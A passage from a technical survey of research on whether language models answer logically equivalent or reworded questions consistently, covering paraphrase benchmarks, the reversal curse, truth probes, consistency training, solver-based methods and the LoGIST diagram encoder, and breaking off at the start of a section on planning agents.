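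GPT-5-mini changed its answer to nearly a third of the questions when they were rewritten, going from right to wrong on 278 pairs and from wrong to right on 314. Because these changes mostly cancelled out, its accuracy rose only from 70.0% on the original questions to 72.0% on the rewritten ones.

Earlier studies had separated accuracy from consistency. Jiang and Zhai cite 2021 work by Yanai Elazar and colleagues, who counted how often a model was right on every paraphrase of a question, and 2022 work by Myeongjun Jang and colleagues, who showed that answers can be inconsistent even when accuracy is equal. In 2024, Xinyun Chen and colleagues found that models also reason differently when the order of the premises changes.

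### Contrapositives and double negations

Gu and Chen built 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four rewritings, for 1,750 questions in all. The families divide equally among seven kinds of reasoning, including syllogisms, nested negations, conditional fallacies and inferences with "all" and "some". In April 2026 they put these questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran the two GPT-5.4 models both without reasoning before the answer and with high reasoning effort.

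Their main measure is family consistency, the share of families in which a model answers all five questions correctly. This is stricter than invariance, because a model that makes the same mistake on all five questions is invariant but still fails. Family consistency can't exceed base accuracy, since the base question is one of the five. Some gap between the two figures is therefore almost inevitable, even if wording has no effect on the model's accuracy.

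A better comparison is with five independent answers. If a model has a 98.9% chance of answering any question correctly, it gets five in a row right with a probability of 0.989⁵, or 94.6%. The third column of this table applies that calculation to each model's base accuracy, and the other figures are Gu and Chen's (all in percent):

| Model | Base accuracy | Five independent answers | Family consistency | Contrapositive | Double negation |
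|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 94.6 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high effort | 96.0 | 81.5 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 94.6 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 92.9 | 69.2 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 77.8 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 85.4 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 93.2 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 |

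Only GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4 without reasoning fall below the figure for independent answers, by 34 and 8 points respectively. The other models are above it because their mistakes cluster in the same families. For those models, the gap between accuracy and consistency is not evidence that rewriting a question causes mistakes.

GPT-5.4-mini had trouble with particular rewritings. Its success rate was 72.4% on contrapositives and 84.6% on double negations, but 94.6% on questions with a reversed answer and 98.7% on passive-voice versions, which Gu and Chen included as a control. One bad answer is enough to fail a family, and multiplying these four rates gives about 57%, close to the 60.3% of families the model got entirely right. So the low score comes mainly from the two forms it handled badly and doesn't mean that the model was erratic in general.

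Double negation and contraposition are also two of the five pairs used earlier to compare theories of belief, and the topic theory treats the two sentences in each of these pairs as the same belief. But replacing a conditional with its contrapositive also changes the inference the model has to make. In the base version, the model only has to apply "if it is raining, the ground is wet" to the fact that it is raining. In the rewritten version, the conditional is "if the ground is dry, it is not raining", so the model has to see that the ground can't be dry, because then it would not be raining. People find this inference harder too, as noted earlier.

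### What more reasoning changes

High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's family consistency from 60.3% to 85.4%. Instructing the model to think step by step, without the higher setting, raised it only to 61.7%. With high effort, GPT-5.4's overall consistency stayed at 86.6%, but it rose from 50% to 94% on nested negations and from 84% to 98% on conditional fallacies, and fell from 92% to 20% on the questions with "all" and "some".

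The fall came from answers of "cannot be determined". GPT-5.4 gave this answer to 5 of the 250 quantifier questions without reasoning and to 119 with high reasoning effort, and Gu and Chen count every one as wrong. The 119 include 24 of the 50 base questions and 38 of the 50 double negations. Much of the fall was therefore a loss of accuracy unrelated to rewriting, although the model also gave this answer more often when the question contained a double negation.

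Some of these answers may be defensible. Most people in conversation would infer "Some hens in the yard are brown" from "All the hens in the yard are brown", and the inference is valid in traditional syllogistic logic. It is invalid in modern logic because, if the yard has no hens, the premise is true and the conclusion is false. Gu and Chen describe the inferences in this category as valid, but if any of them have this form, there is a reason to answer "cannot be determined".

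The same counts show a problem with the success rates for individual rewritings. Gu and Chen define each rate as the share of families in which the model answers both the base question and the rewriting correctly. By that definition, GPT-5.4 could score at most 89.1% with 38 double negations wrong, yet they report 95.4%. The reported figure would make sense if it counted answers consistent with the base answer, whether or not they are correct. The two ways of counting give nearly the same result for GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning, because it got nearly all the base questions right.

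In Jiang and Zhai's test, reasoning helped much more. For lines of up to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to both versions of a question 79.2% of the time without reasoning, 96.0% with low effort and 99.4% with high effort. For lines of 2,048 people, the model with high effort correctly answered 94.0% of the original questions but only 65.0% of the rewritten ones, although it generated about 16,000 tokens (fragments of text) of reasoning per question and never reached its token limit. The test also presented the information differently for these longest lines, so length alone may not be the cause.

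### Agreement from habit

On those longest lines, low effort produced more agreement than high effort (82.5% compared with 67.0%), even though it was much less accurate. This is because a model's answers can agree when it favours one answer. If a model answers "yes" 80% of the time whatever the question, two unrelated answers will agree with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%.

Jiang and Zhai correct for this. If ι is the observed rate of agreement and q is the share of "yes" answers, then:

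κ = (ι − ιₑ) / (1 − ιₑ), where ιₑ = q² + (1 − q)²

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means no more agreement than the model's preference for one answer would produce. At low effort on the longest lines, κ was 0.05. The small open model Qwen3.5-9B gave consistent answers to 75.3% of pairs about lines of eight people, but its average κ across all nine lengths was 0.00.

This preference can depend on a single pair of words. GPT-4.1 answered 93.1% of the original questions correctly when they described people standing in front of or behind one another, but 70.9% when they described people standing to the left or right. In the left-right version, it said "yes" to 78% of the original questions, though the correct answer was "yes" for only half of them. Rewriting the statements improved its accuracy in that version. A researcher who had used only one pair of words would have reached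 a different conclusion about which models are stable.

The equivalence of "in front of" and "behind" also depends on what the words mean, not on logic alone. Jiang and Zhai used invented words to reduce the role of familiar ones. Qwen3.5-27B gave matching answers 87.6% of the time with invented comparatives. With invented words for directions, no model they tested gave matching answers noticeably more often than chance, even when the prompt explained how the two words were related.

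In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models for the same habit, using 14,320 questions about words like "probably", "might" and "must". For example, if Savir must be at the party, is it true that he will probably be there? Is it false? A model that answers "yes" to both contradicts itself. They calculated each model's accuracy separately on questions where the right answer is "yes" and questions where it is "no", and called the lower of the two the competence floor. A model that always says "yes" has a floor of 0, and one that answers at random has a floor of 0.5.

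Only 9 of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5. Google's open model Gemma 4 31B was highest at 0.675, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.642, while Claude Opus 4.7 reached 0.570. The very small Qwen3 0.6B had an overall accuracy of 54.8% but a floor of 0.095, because it said "yes" to almost everything. Negation wasn't the only cause of these scores, since the number of models above 0.5 rose only from 9 to 10 when Hasan and colleagues used just the questions without it.

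For these results, Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever a model allowed it, and set it to the lowest level for OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models. GPT-5.4's agreement in the other test rose by 17 points with a little reasoning, so the scores probably understate what several of these models can do.

### Separating wording from noise and difficulty

Gu and Chen report no baseline for how much a model's answers vary when the same question is repeated. They set the temperature to 0 for every model except o4-mini, which doesn't offer the setting. Their passive-voice questions partly make up for the missing baseline, because random variation could hardly explain why GPT-5.4-mini failed 28% of contrapositives but only 1% of passives.

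Liu and colleagues, who trained models with the decision diagrams described earlier, did measure a baseline. They tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B on deduction problems. Each problem gives facts and rules about a person, and the model must classify a statement as true, false or uncertain. A program rewrites the rules but leaves the facts and the statement unchanged. It can turn conditionals into disjunctions, add double negations, or apply De Morgan's laws, which turn "not both" into "not the one or not the other". In a mixed version, the program selects among these rewrites at random for each step of the deduction.

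The models changed 21.1% to 37.5% of their labels between the original and mixed versions. For every model, this was about 20 points more than when it saw the original problems twice, which implies that the least stable model changed roughly 17% of its labels on repetition alone. Without this baseline, nearly half of that model's inconsistency would look like sensitivity to logical form. Qwen3-Next-80B changed only 2.6% of its labels on repetition.

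But the effects of wording and difficulty are hard to separate. The mixed problems were also harder, with accuracy falling by up to 20 points. Liu and colleagues argue that difficulty isn't the main cause of the changed labels, because if it were, most changes would be from right to wrong. When they compared the mixed version with the disjunction-only version, the changes were nearly symmetric, with o3 going from right to wrong on 12.5% of problems and from wrong to right on 10.8%.

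That comparison is between two rewritten versions. If accuracy falls from the original to a rewritten version, more labels must have changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Suppose a model changes 30% of its labels and its accuracy falls by 20 percentage points. At least 20% of its labels must have changed from right to wrong, and at most 5% can have changed from wrong to right.

Guessing would also produce symmetric changes. If a model can't solve a problem in either of two difficult forms, it may guess right on one and wrong on the other, and it is equally likely to be right on either. Liu and colleagues measured the run-to-run baseline on the original problems, where the models were more accurate and probably more consistent in their answers. Repeating the rewritten problems as well would show how much of the disagreement comes from guessing. Their results establish that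 the rewriting disrupts the models, but not that the models could solve both versions and failed to see that they were equivalent.

In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) control for difficulty by keeping only the questions that a model has shown it can answer. They took true mathematical statements from the library of the proof-checking program Lean, had GPT-4o reword each in several ways, and asked nine models whether each version was true or false. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.3 70B. Some rewordings only reverse a comparison, changing "√x ≥ 0" to "0 ≤ √x". Others unpack a definition, replacing "prime" with "has exactly two positive divisors".

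On a first set of 50 theorems, DeepSeek V3 answered every version correctly for 82% of the theorems, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for only 50%. Their accuracies on single questions were much closer, at 96.4% and 86.0%. Thomas and Thomas randomly shuffled each model's right and wrong answers among the questions to check how much of the 32-point difference follows from accuracy alone. The difference grew to 40.3 points after shuffling, so accuracy by itself explains most of the ranking. In the real answers, unlike the shuffled ones, a model that failed one version of a theorem was more likely than chance to fail another.

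They then kept the 43 theorems that every model got right in the original wording. DeepSeek V3 got at least one rewording wrong for 4.7% of these theorems and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 41.9%. Each theorem has about six rewordings, so these figures are higher than the failure rate for a single rewording. If failures were independent, that rate would be about 9% for Haiku and less than 1% for DeepSeek.

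Some of these failures were consistent rather than random. Thomas and Thomas asked each question eight times at a temperature of 0.7 and counted a failure as systematic if the model was right at most twice. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed systematically on 35.4% of the theorems it knew in their original wording, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10.6% and DeepSeek V3 on 4.0%. Haiku's difference from the rest is well outside the margin of error, but the sample is too small to rank the models in the middle.

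All the theorems are true, so a model could do well by answering "true" every time. To check for this, Thomas and Thomas wrote a subtly false version of each theorem, for example by dropping a condition, and reworded those too. Both Claude models were more consistent on the false statements than on the true ones. Haiku was right on every version of 82% of the false statements but only 50% of the true ones. Rewording more often led Haiku to reject a true statement than to accept a false one.

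### When the rewriting changes the question

These tests assume that the rewritten question has the same answer as the original. Thomas and Thomas audited 15 rewordings in which GPT-4o had varied words like "if" and "exactly when", and found that 7 were wrong. For example, one theorem is that a number that divides two others also divides their sum. GPT-4o changed this to say that a number "divides the sum of two numbers exactly when it divides each", which is false because 2 divides 1 + 1 but doesn't divide 1. Models that answered "false" were right, but the test counted them as inconsistent. Removing the faulty items cut the failure rate for this kind of rewording from 22% to about 11%.

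Thomas and Thomas found faulty rewordings with little effort by looking for those that at least six of the nine models got wrong after getting the original right. This method caught all seven errors. However, it cannot distinguish a faulty rewording from a correct one that misleads most models, which a test of invariance should keep, so someone still has to read the flagged items. The method can also miss errors. On MathCheck, an existing benchmark of school mathematics, it flagged 4 of 129 problems but missed four other faulty paraphrases that Thomas and Thomas found by reading, because the models had answered as the benchmark expected.

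Gu and Chen checked their questions by hand, but some of their examples are only roughly equivalent. They treat "Is the ground made wet?" as the passive of "Is the ground wet?", though the first question suggests that something is wetting the ground. They use "If someone claimed cats are not mammals, would that claim be incorrect?" as the "contrapositive" of a question about whether cats are mammals. It has the same answer, but it isn't a contrapositive. In another family, the base question is whether an animal is necessarily a dog, and the supposed negation is whether we can rule out that it is a dog. Neither question is the negation of the other, and the correct answer to both is "no". None of these examples explains GPT-5.4-mini's trouble with contrapositives, but they make it less clear what each column of results measures.

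Liu and colleagues' rewritten rules are equivalent to the originals in symbols, but the English is sometimes ambiguous. In one problem, Aurora contributes to film preservation if she collects videodisks or appreciates film history. The rewritten rule is "It is not the case that Aurora collects videodisks or appreciates film history ...". The comma is meant to show that "it is not the case" covers only the first two claims. If it covers the whole sentence, the rule says that she does none of the three things, and the correct answer is reversed. A model that reads the sentence this way has parsed awkward English differently from the researchers, but has not necessarily missed an equivalence.

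The most striking example comes from Hasan and colleagues. They compared questions that begin "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that" with the same questions beginning "Is it not correct that" or "Is it not valid to conclude that". Taken literally, the two forms are equivalent. These are some of the results:

| Model | Accuracy with "incorrect" or "invalid" | Accuracy with "not correct" or "not valid" | "Yes" answers to the "not" form |
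|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6% | 13.7% | 75.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2% | 29.8% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.7% | 59.1% | 17.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on these yes-or-no questions was 17.5%. Confusion would produce about 50%, so Sonnet must have been giving the opposite of the expected answer quite reliably. A simple explanation is that in ordinary English, "Is it not correct that Savir might come?" asks for agreement, and someone who thinks he might come says "yes". Scored by that reading, Sonnet was right about 82.5% of the time, slightly better than with "incorrect". Hasan and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity and suggest that it confuses the models, but the strongest models' results fit a consistent conversational reading better than confusion.

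If so, a test that accepts only the literal answer penalizes models for understanding the question as most speakers would. The same applies to "Does it not follow that", on which the 29 models together scored 29.2%, compared with 48.8% to 58.4% on the four other negated forms. Researchers need to know how people answer two questions before calling them equivalent, and none of these benchmarks includes a comparison group of ordinary speakers who answered both versions of its questions.

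### Beyond rewording

A model can also treat the same inference differently depending on the task. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) asked 24 models to write and check proofs in a simple formal language. The models often wrote proofs containing faulty steps that they correctly rejected when shown those steps alone. Ambiguous English can't explain this inconsistency, because the proofs are in symbols and a program checks them.

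Most of the rewritings in these tests, such as double negations and reversed comparisons, are easy for people. The tests therefore provide little evidence about how models handle equivalences that take real work to discover, such as that between the Axiom of Choice and the Well-Ordering Theorem. The newest models in the main experiments are GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, so it is unknown how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would do. GPT-5.4's near-perfect agreement on lines of up to 1,024 people suggests that short questions may soon be too easy to reveal many inconsistencies, at least when a model has time to reason. Its failures on the longest lines suggest that researchers could still find some by making the problems larger.

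## Why language models answer differently, and what reduces it

A language model learns by predicting each fragment of a text from the fragments before it. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce a loss:

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the fragment at position t, and p is the probability the model gave it. Each text adds its own terms to this sum, but no term compares how the model processes two equivalent texts. The loss can therefore be low even if the model's internal states for the two texts are very different.

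Some difference is unavoidable, since "Amy is in front of" and "Bob is behind" need different next words. A model could still keep a single record of who is in front of whom and use it for both sentences. Training doesn't require this, but may favour it indirectly because one record takes up less room than two. Models also learn to predict what people write, whether or not it is true, as Berglund, Tong and colleagues point out in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). If people write more confidently about the Axiom of Choice than about the Well-Ordering Theorem, a model that predicts their writing well will reproduce the difference.

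### The reversal curse

Berglund and colleagues found that a model trained on "A is B" may be unable to answer a question about B whose answer is A. They used invented celebrities, so the facts could not have been in the models' earlier training data. One training sentence was "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For 30 facts the name always came first, and for another 30 the description did. They phrased each of these facts in 30 ways, keeping the order the same. They also included other facts in both orders so that the model could learn that such sentences can be reversed.

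The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, gave these results:

| Order in training | Accuracy when the question keeps the order | Accuracy when the question reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When asked who directed the film, the model gave the right name no higher a probability than a random name. Smaller GPT-3 models and Llama-1 failed in the same way, and so did a small GPT-3 model trained on a larger set of facts.

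Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 real celebrities, and it named a parent 79% of the time. When they gave it those parents' names and asked for the child, it succeeded 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This evidence is weaker, because they didn't know what texts GPT-4 was trained on, and it may have been trained to avoid identifying private people. But Llama-1 models without that kind of training were also much better at naming parents than children.

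GPT-4 is much like Jack, who could say where Beatrice Ogden lives but not who lives in 23-H. People also find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as GPT-4's.

Swapping A and B is a fair test only if the original statement implies the reversed one. "A dog is an animal" doesn't imply "An animal is a dog", so *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) requires the reversed question to use the inverse relation, such as "is a child of" for "is a parent of". "A is a parent of B" and "B is a child of A" are equivalent because of what "parent" and "child" mean. "A is B" and "B is A" are logically equivalent in the strict sense only when "is" expresses identity, as in a sentence identifying a film's only director.

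### Why the reverse fact is missing

Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" adds information about B to the model's representation of A. Nothing in that training step rewards adding information about A to the representation of B. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) also attributes part of the problem to the training objective. Other researchers have blamed a bias in how models recall facts, or entangled representations of concepts.

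*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the first explanation for a very simple one-layer model. In simplified form, the model has a weight from each name to each other name. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises the weight from Alice to Bob. It doesn't raise the weight from Bob to Alice above the weights from Bob to other names, so the model gives all the candidates the same score when asked for Bob's wife.

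Their remedy is to add sentences that seem to contain no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These raise the weight from each name to itself. Many sets of weights would fit the enlarged training data, but in this setting training tends towards those with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of a matrix's size that is lower when its rows are multiples of one another. Suppose the weights from Alice to Bob, Alice to Alice and Bob to Bob are all 1. The nuclear norm is then √5, or about 2.24, if the weight from Bob to Alice is 0, and 2 if that weight is 1. Training therefore raises the weight from Bob to Alice too, although the training data contains no sentence about Bob's wife.

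In a real model with a billion parameters, the remedy raised accuracy on reversed questions from about 0 to 50%, but only when Ma and colleagues wrote "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeated each forward fact six times. With plainer sentences, the model never learned the reverse facts and often answered that Bob's wife was Bob. The method worked for names like "Sophia", but accuracy fell to 10% for names three tokens long, such as "Catalina", so the model hadn't learned that marriage is symmetrical.

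### Two entries for one fact

Another remedy is to hide words anywhere in a sentence and train the model to fill them in. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this on several sets of facts. They showed the models most facts in both directions but withheld the reverse of the test facts. For invented celebrities, BERT-Large, which is built to fill in missing words, answered 86.4% of the reversed questions correctly. Gemma 3 4B, an ordinary language model trained on masked text, reached 45.0%. With ordinary training, accuracy was near 0%.

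When the first name in a fact (A in "A is B") was never hidden during training, accuracy fell to 0% in every dataset where this was tested. The models could answer "Who is B?" only if they had been trained to predict A from B.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal states for a fact and its reverse, and found them far apart. They also trained a simple classifier on the differences between pairs of states. In Gemma, it couldn't distinguish a fact paired with its reverse from a fact paired with an unrelated one. In BERT, it confused the reverse with other facts about the same subject. These results suggest that the models store a fact and its reverse separately. The classifier could detect only linear relationships, so a nonlinear link may exist.

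By October 2026, researchers had not removed the problem by changing the kind of model. Diffusion language models fill in text in any order, which weakens the asymmetry, but *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that recent analyses still find reversal failures in them. It describes the same problem in model editing, where after a researcher changes a stored fact, the model gives the new answer only to the forward question.

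Ma and Coda-Forno's experiments used models with at most 4 billion parameters, so they don't show how often the largest current models fail. Berglund and colleagues expected large training sets to hide the problem for well-known facts, which appear in both orders, but not for facts that people rarely state in reverse.

### Retrieving a fact and using a premise

The reversal curse largely disappears when the fact is in the prompt. After three worked examples, even a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters reversed at least 96% of the statements in its prompt. So the model has difficulty retrieving facts it learned in training rather than understanding the word "is".

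Most of the failures in the previous section have a different source. In the deduction problems that Liu and colleagues rewrote, the prompt contains every fact and rule the model needs. A model could solve all of these problems and still be unable to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, and training on reversed facts wouldn't help a model follow a double negation.

Direction can also matter within a prompt. In *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026), a model had to chain several lookups in a table. It learned to do this almost perfectly when the prompt listed the inverse table explicitly, but it couldn't learn to chain the lookups when it had to find an entry on the right of a line and report the one on the left.

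### Looking for a shared representation of truth

Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal states to separate true statements from false ones. If a probe still works on negated or reworded statements, that is evidence that the model represents their truth in the same way. Negation is a useful check because it reverses the truth value and changes little else, so a probe that has only learned to recognize familiar sentences will fail.

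Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argued in 2024 that probes fail on negations. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions this and suggests that success depends more on the language model than on the probe. The paper tests this by training a probe on plain statements about a subject, such as animals, and applying it to the negations of those statements, using Llama models of increasing ability.

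Evidence on rewording is less encouraging. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) finds that probes perform worse as the wording becomes less predictable to the model. This happened in every model family tested, even where the model still answered correctly. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports a sharper fall for an "honesty direction" found in models' activations. It scored at least 0.9997 on the original questions but between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

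A failed probe doesn't prove that the model has no shared representation. The probe may have picked up a feature of the original wording that happened to correlate with truth, and missed a more general one. This seems likely when the model still answers correctly, since something in it must carry the information.

### Longer reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning can restate an awkward rule in a simpler form before using it. This approach isn't limited to one kind of rewording, and it greatly improved GPT-5.4-mini's consistency in Gu and Chen's tests. Writing out the reasoning can also bring stored facts into the prompt. For example, a model that can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son could list actors, recall each one's mother and look for a match. But it needs a good guess about where to start, as Stalnaker's machine does when it searches for the factors of 1591.

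The gains vary by model. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) sorts models' answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, into three classes and compares the totals before and after paraphrasing. With reasoning switched on, the largest change in any class fell from 8.7 to 0.7 percentage points for the smallest Qwen3 model but rose from 2.0 to 3.2 for the next size up. These are net changes, so answers that changed in opposite directions cancel out.

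Longer reasoning doesn't guarantee consistent answers either, because the model reasons about each version of a question separately and may make a mistake in only one of them.

### Training on rewritten examples

Training on rewritings helps with the kinds of rewriting it includes. After training on the 30 phrasings of each invented fact, GPT-3 could answer new questions that followed the same order, but it did no better on questions that reversed it. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed, except within names and other chosen phrases. Because this training included the reversed order, it fits the same pattern that they report much better results on reversed questions.

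Consistency training adds a direct penalty for disagreement. If x and x′ are equivalent questions, the loss can include a term such as

λ · D(p(· | x), p(· | x′))

where D measures how far apart the model's two sets of answer probabilities are, and λ sets how much this counts. The penalty is zero for a model that says "yes" to everything, so it has to be combined with a reward for correct answers. It also applies only to pairs that researchers have generated. Agreement on contrapositives might carry over to De Morgan's laws, but only a test on forms left out of training can show that.

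*Latent Reasoning Does Not Lack Signal, It Lacks Invariance* (Malarkkan, Roy Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to make answers more consistent without further training, for models that carry out intermediate steps as vectors instead of words. Earlier researchers had steered such vectors by the difference between a stronger and a weaker version of the model. The new method keeps only the directions in which the two versions regularly differ across 200 sample problems, to remove the effects of wording. Agreement between paraphrases was 11.4% higher than with earlier steering methods, and accuracy was about the same. The main experiments used GPT-2, a model from 2019, with separate training for each benchmark, so the result may not carry over to current systems.

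### Translating the problem for a solver

A language model can also translate a problem into formulas and leave the deduction to a solver, a program that applies the rules of logic. If the solver finishes, it gives the same answer for any logically equivalent sets of formulas. This is general invariance, but only for the formulas, because the model's translation can still vary. For example, the awkward rule about Aurora and film preservation has two readings, and a solver that receives the wrong one will return a wrong answer with no indication of the error.

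Liu and colleagues measured this by having Llama 3.1 8B translate their mixed problems. Only 15.3% of the translations matched the correct formulas exactly, and 73.6% had the correct structure. Most mismatches came from different names for the same predicate. These mismatches are harmless if the model uses one name throughout a problem, but if one rule ends in "faces challenges" and the next begins with "has difficulties", the solver can't connect the two rules.

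In *Sound and Complete Neuro-symbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025) use the language model to judge only atomic sentences and a logic to calculate the rest. The program separately prompts the model to verify and to refute each atomic sentence, then saves both answers so that they can't change during the reasoning. For instance, the model might be unable either to verify or to refute that the discovery of America took place in 1492. If the model's answers are all clear, "not", "and" and "or" then work as they do at Jago's worlds where sentences may be true, false, both or neither.

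Allen and colleagues prove that the logic's proof system remains sound and complete, but the logic is weaker than classical logic. Like the theory of belief that uses those worlds, it treats the members of the reordering, double-negation and contraposition pairs as equivalent, but not the members of the other two pairs.

Models can still give inconsistent answers about atomic sentences. A model evaluates "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother" and "Tom Cruise is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son" separately, and nothing makes it give the same answer to both.

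### LoGIST

Liu and colleagues wanted to improve the language model's own reasoning instead of passing the problem to a solver. Listing the relevant equivalence laws in the prompt had little effect. Accuracy on the mixed problems rose from 67.7% to 70.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and fell from 66.9% to 66.1% for Qwen3-Next-80B. Their method, LoGIST, gives the model a numerical summary of the problem's logical structure along with the text.

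It starts by building a decision diagram of the kind described earlier. In one problem, Aurora studies cinema and doesn't collect videodisks. Anyone who watches classics or studies cinema appreciates film history. If Aurora collects videodisks or appreciates film history, she contributes to film preservation. The program applies the rules to the people named, then orders the variables by starting from the question and working back through the rules that bear on it. The diagram shows when all the premises are true together:

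| Node | If false | If true |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora contributes to film preservation | output 0 | go to the next node |
| Aurora appreciates film history | output 0 | go to the next node |
| Aurora collects videodisks | go to the next node | output 0 |
| Aurora studies cinema | output 0 | output 1 |

Rewriting the conditionals as disjunctions or adding double negations leaves this diagram unchanged.

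A second network, the encoder, turns the diagram into a vector. It passes information from node to node along the branches, treating "true" and "false" branches differently, and reads the result at the two outputs. Liu and colleagues use contrastive training to teach it to give similar vectors to diagrams with the same shape, even if they are about different subjects, and dissimilar vectors to diagrams of similar size but different shape.

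Another small network maps the vector into the space of the language model's internal states. The model can then use the vector through an attention mechanism at regular intervals among its layers. A learned gate controls how strongly the vector affects how the model processes the text. The additions slow the model down by about 2%.

For the main test, Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,500 problems whose rules were all conditionals, then tested it on 900 new problems and four rewritten versions of them. One form of training had the model imitate worked solutions. The other two, PPO and GRPO, were kinds of reinforcement learning that reward correct final answers. This table gives the share of answers that changed between the original and rewritten problems, without and with LoGIST:

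| Training | Conditionals as disjunctions | Double negation | De Morgan | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions | 25.7% → 20.1% | 18.4% → 14.2% | 17.9% → 13.1% | 19.0% → 15.8% |
| PPO | 31.5% → 15.3% | 29.7% → 15.9% | 32.0% → 15.9% | 30.6% → 13.9% |
| GRPO | 38.1% → 19.9% | 32.5% → 20.1% | 34.7% → 22.4% | 37.1% → 16.6% |

The gains in accuracy were smaller. With GRPO, LoGIST raised accuracy from 70.2% to 73.0% on the original problems, from 62.7% to 66.8% on the mixed ones, and from 62.1% to 65.0% on FOLIO, a set of problems written by people.

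The diagram's effect depends on how the model receives it. When Liu and colleagues wrote the diagram out in the prompt, the model trained on worked solutions changed 21.3% of its answers on the mixed problems, compared with 19.0% without any diagram. Using an encoder without the contrastive training removed most of the benefit in a smaller Qwen model.

This gain is better evidence of general invariance than a gain on familiar rewritings would be, because the language model had seen only conditionals in training. But much of the generalizing is done by the program that builds the diagram, which gives equivalent problems the same diagram before the language model is involved. The remaining inconsistency must come from the text, which still differs between versions, or from random variation. Liu and colleagues give no baseline for random variation in these trained models.

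The diagram also contains the answer. In Aurora's case, the first node leads straight to 0 if she doesn't contribute to film preservation, so the premises can't all be true unless she does. A short program could get the answer from the diagram every time, while the language model with LoGIST answers about two thirds of the mixed problems correctly.

However, that program would need correct formulas, while LoGIST tolerates some errors in them. When Llama's own translations replaced the correct formulas, LoGIST's accuracy on the mixed problems fell only from 66.8% to 65.6%. A solver might still do better with the same translations if the predicate names within each problem matched, since 73.6% of the translations had the right structure.

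## Planning agents and equivalent descriptions of one task

An agent that acts needs a plan, and whether it finds one can depend on how someone has described its task. Planning programs usually receive tasks in a simple format, which Vallati, Chrpa and colleagues (2020) define in *On the Importance of Domain Model Configuration for Automated Planning Engines*:

- A **state** is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. Any fact outside the set is false.
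- An **action** has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can use it, and effects, which make some facts true and others false.
- A **goal** is a set of facts. A plan solves the task if its actions lead from the initial state to a state that contains the whole goal.

Suppose a courier has a parcel in her van. The action "deliver" requires the fact "in van" to be true. It makes "delivered" true and "in van" false. If the goal is "delivered", a plan with one action achieves it.

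### When two descriptions allow the same plans

Two descriptions of a task are equivalent if they allow the same plans, perhaps after renaming. If the only plan is "deliver" and we change "deliver" to "attack" and "delivered" to "planet" throughout the description, the only plan becomes "attack", which is the old plan under a new name.

This differs from logical equivalence, since "delivered" and "planet" aren't logically equivalent. Two tasks can also be equivalent because of what the available actions do. Suppose "deliver" always makes a further fact, "signed", true, and no other action affects either fact. We can then change the goal from "delivered" to "delivered and signed" without changing the plans. These goals aren't logically equivalent, since a parcel can arrive without a signature, but none of the courier's actions bring that about. Logically equivalent goals are true in the same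 states, so they allow the same plans whatever the actions are.

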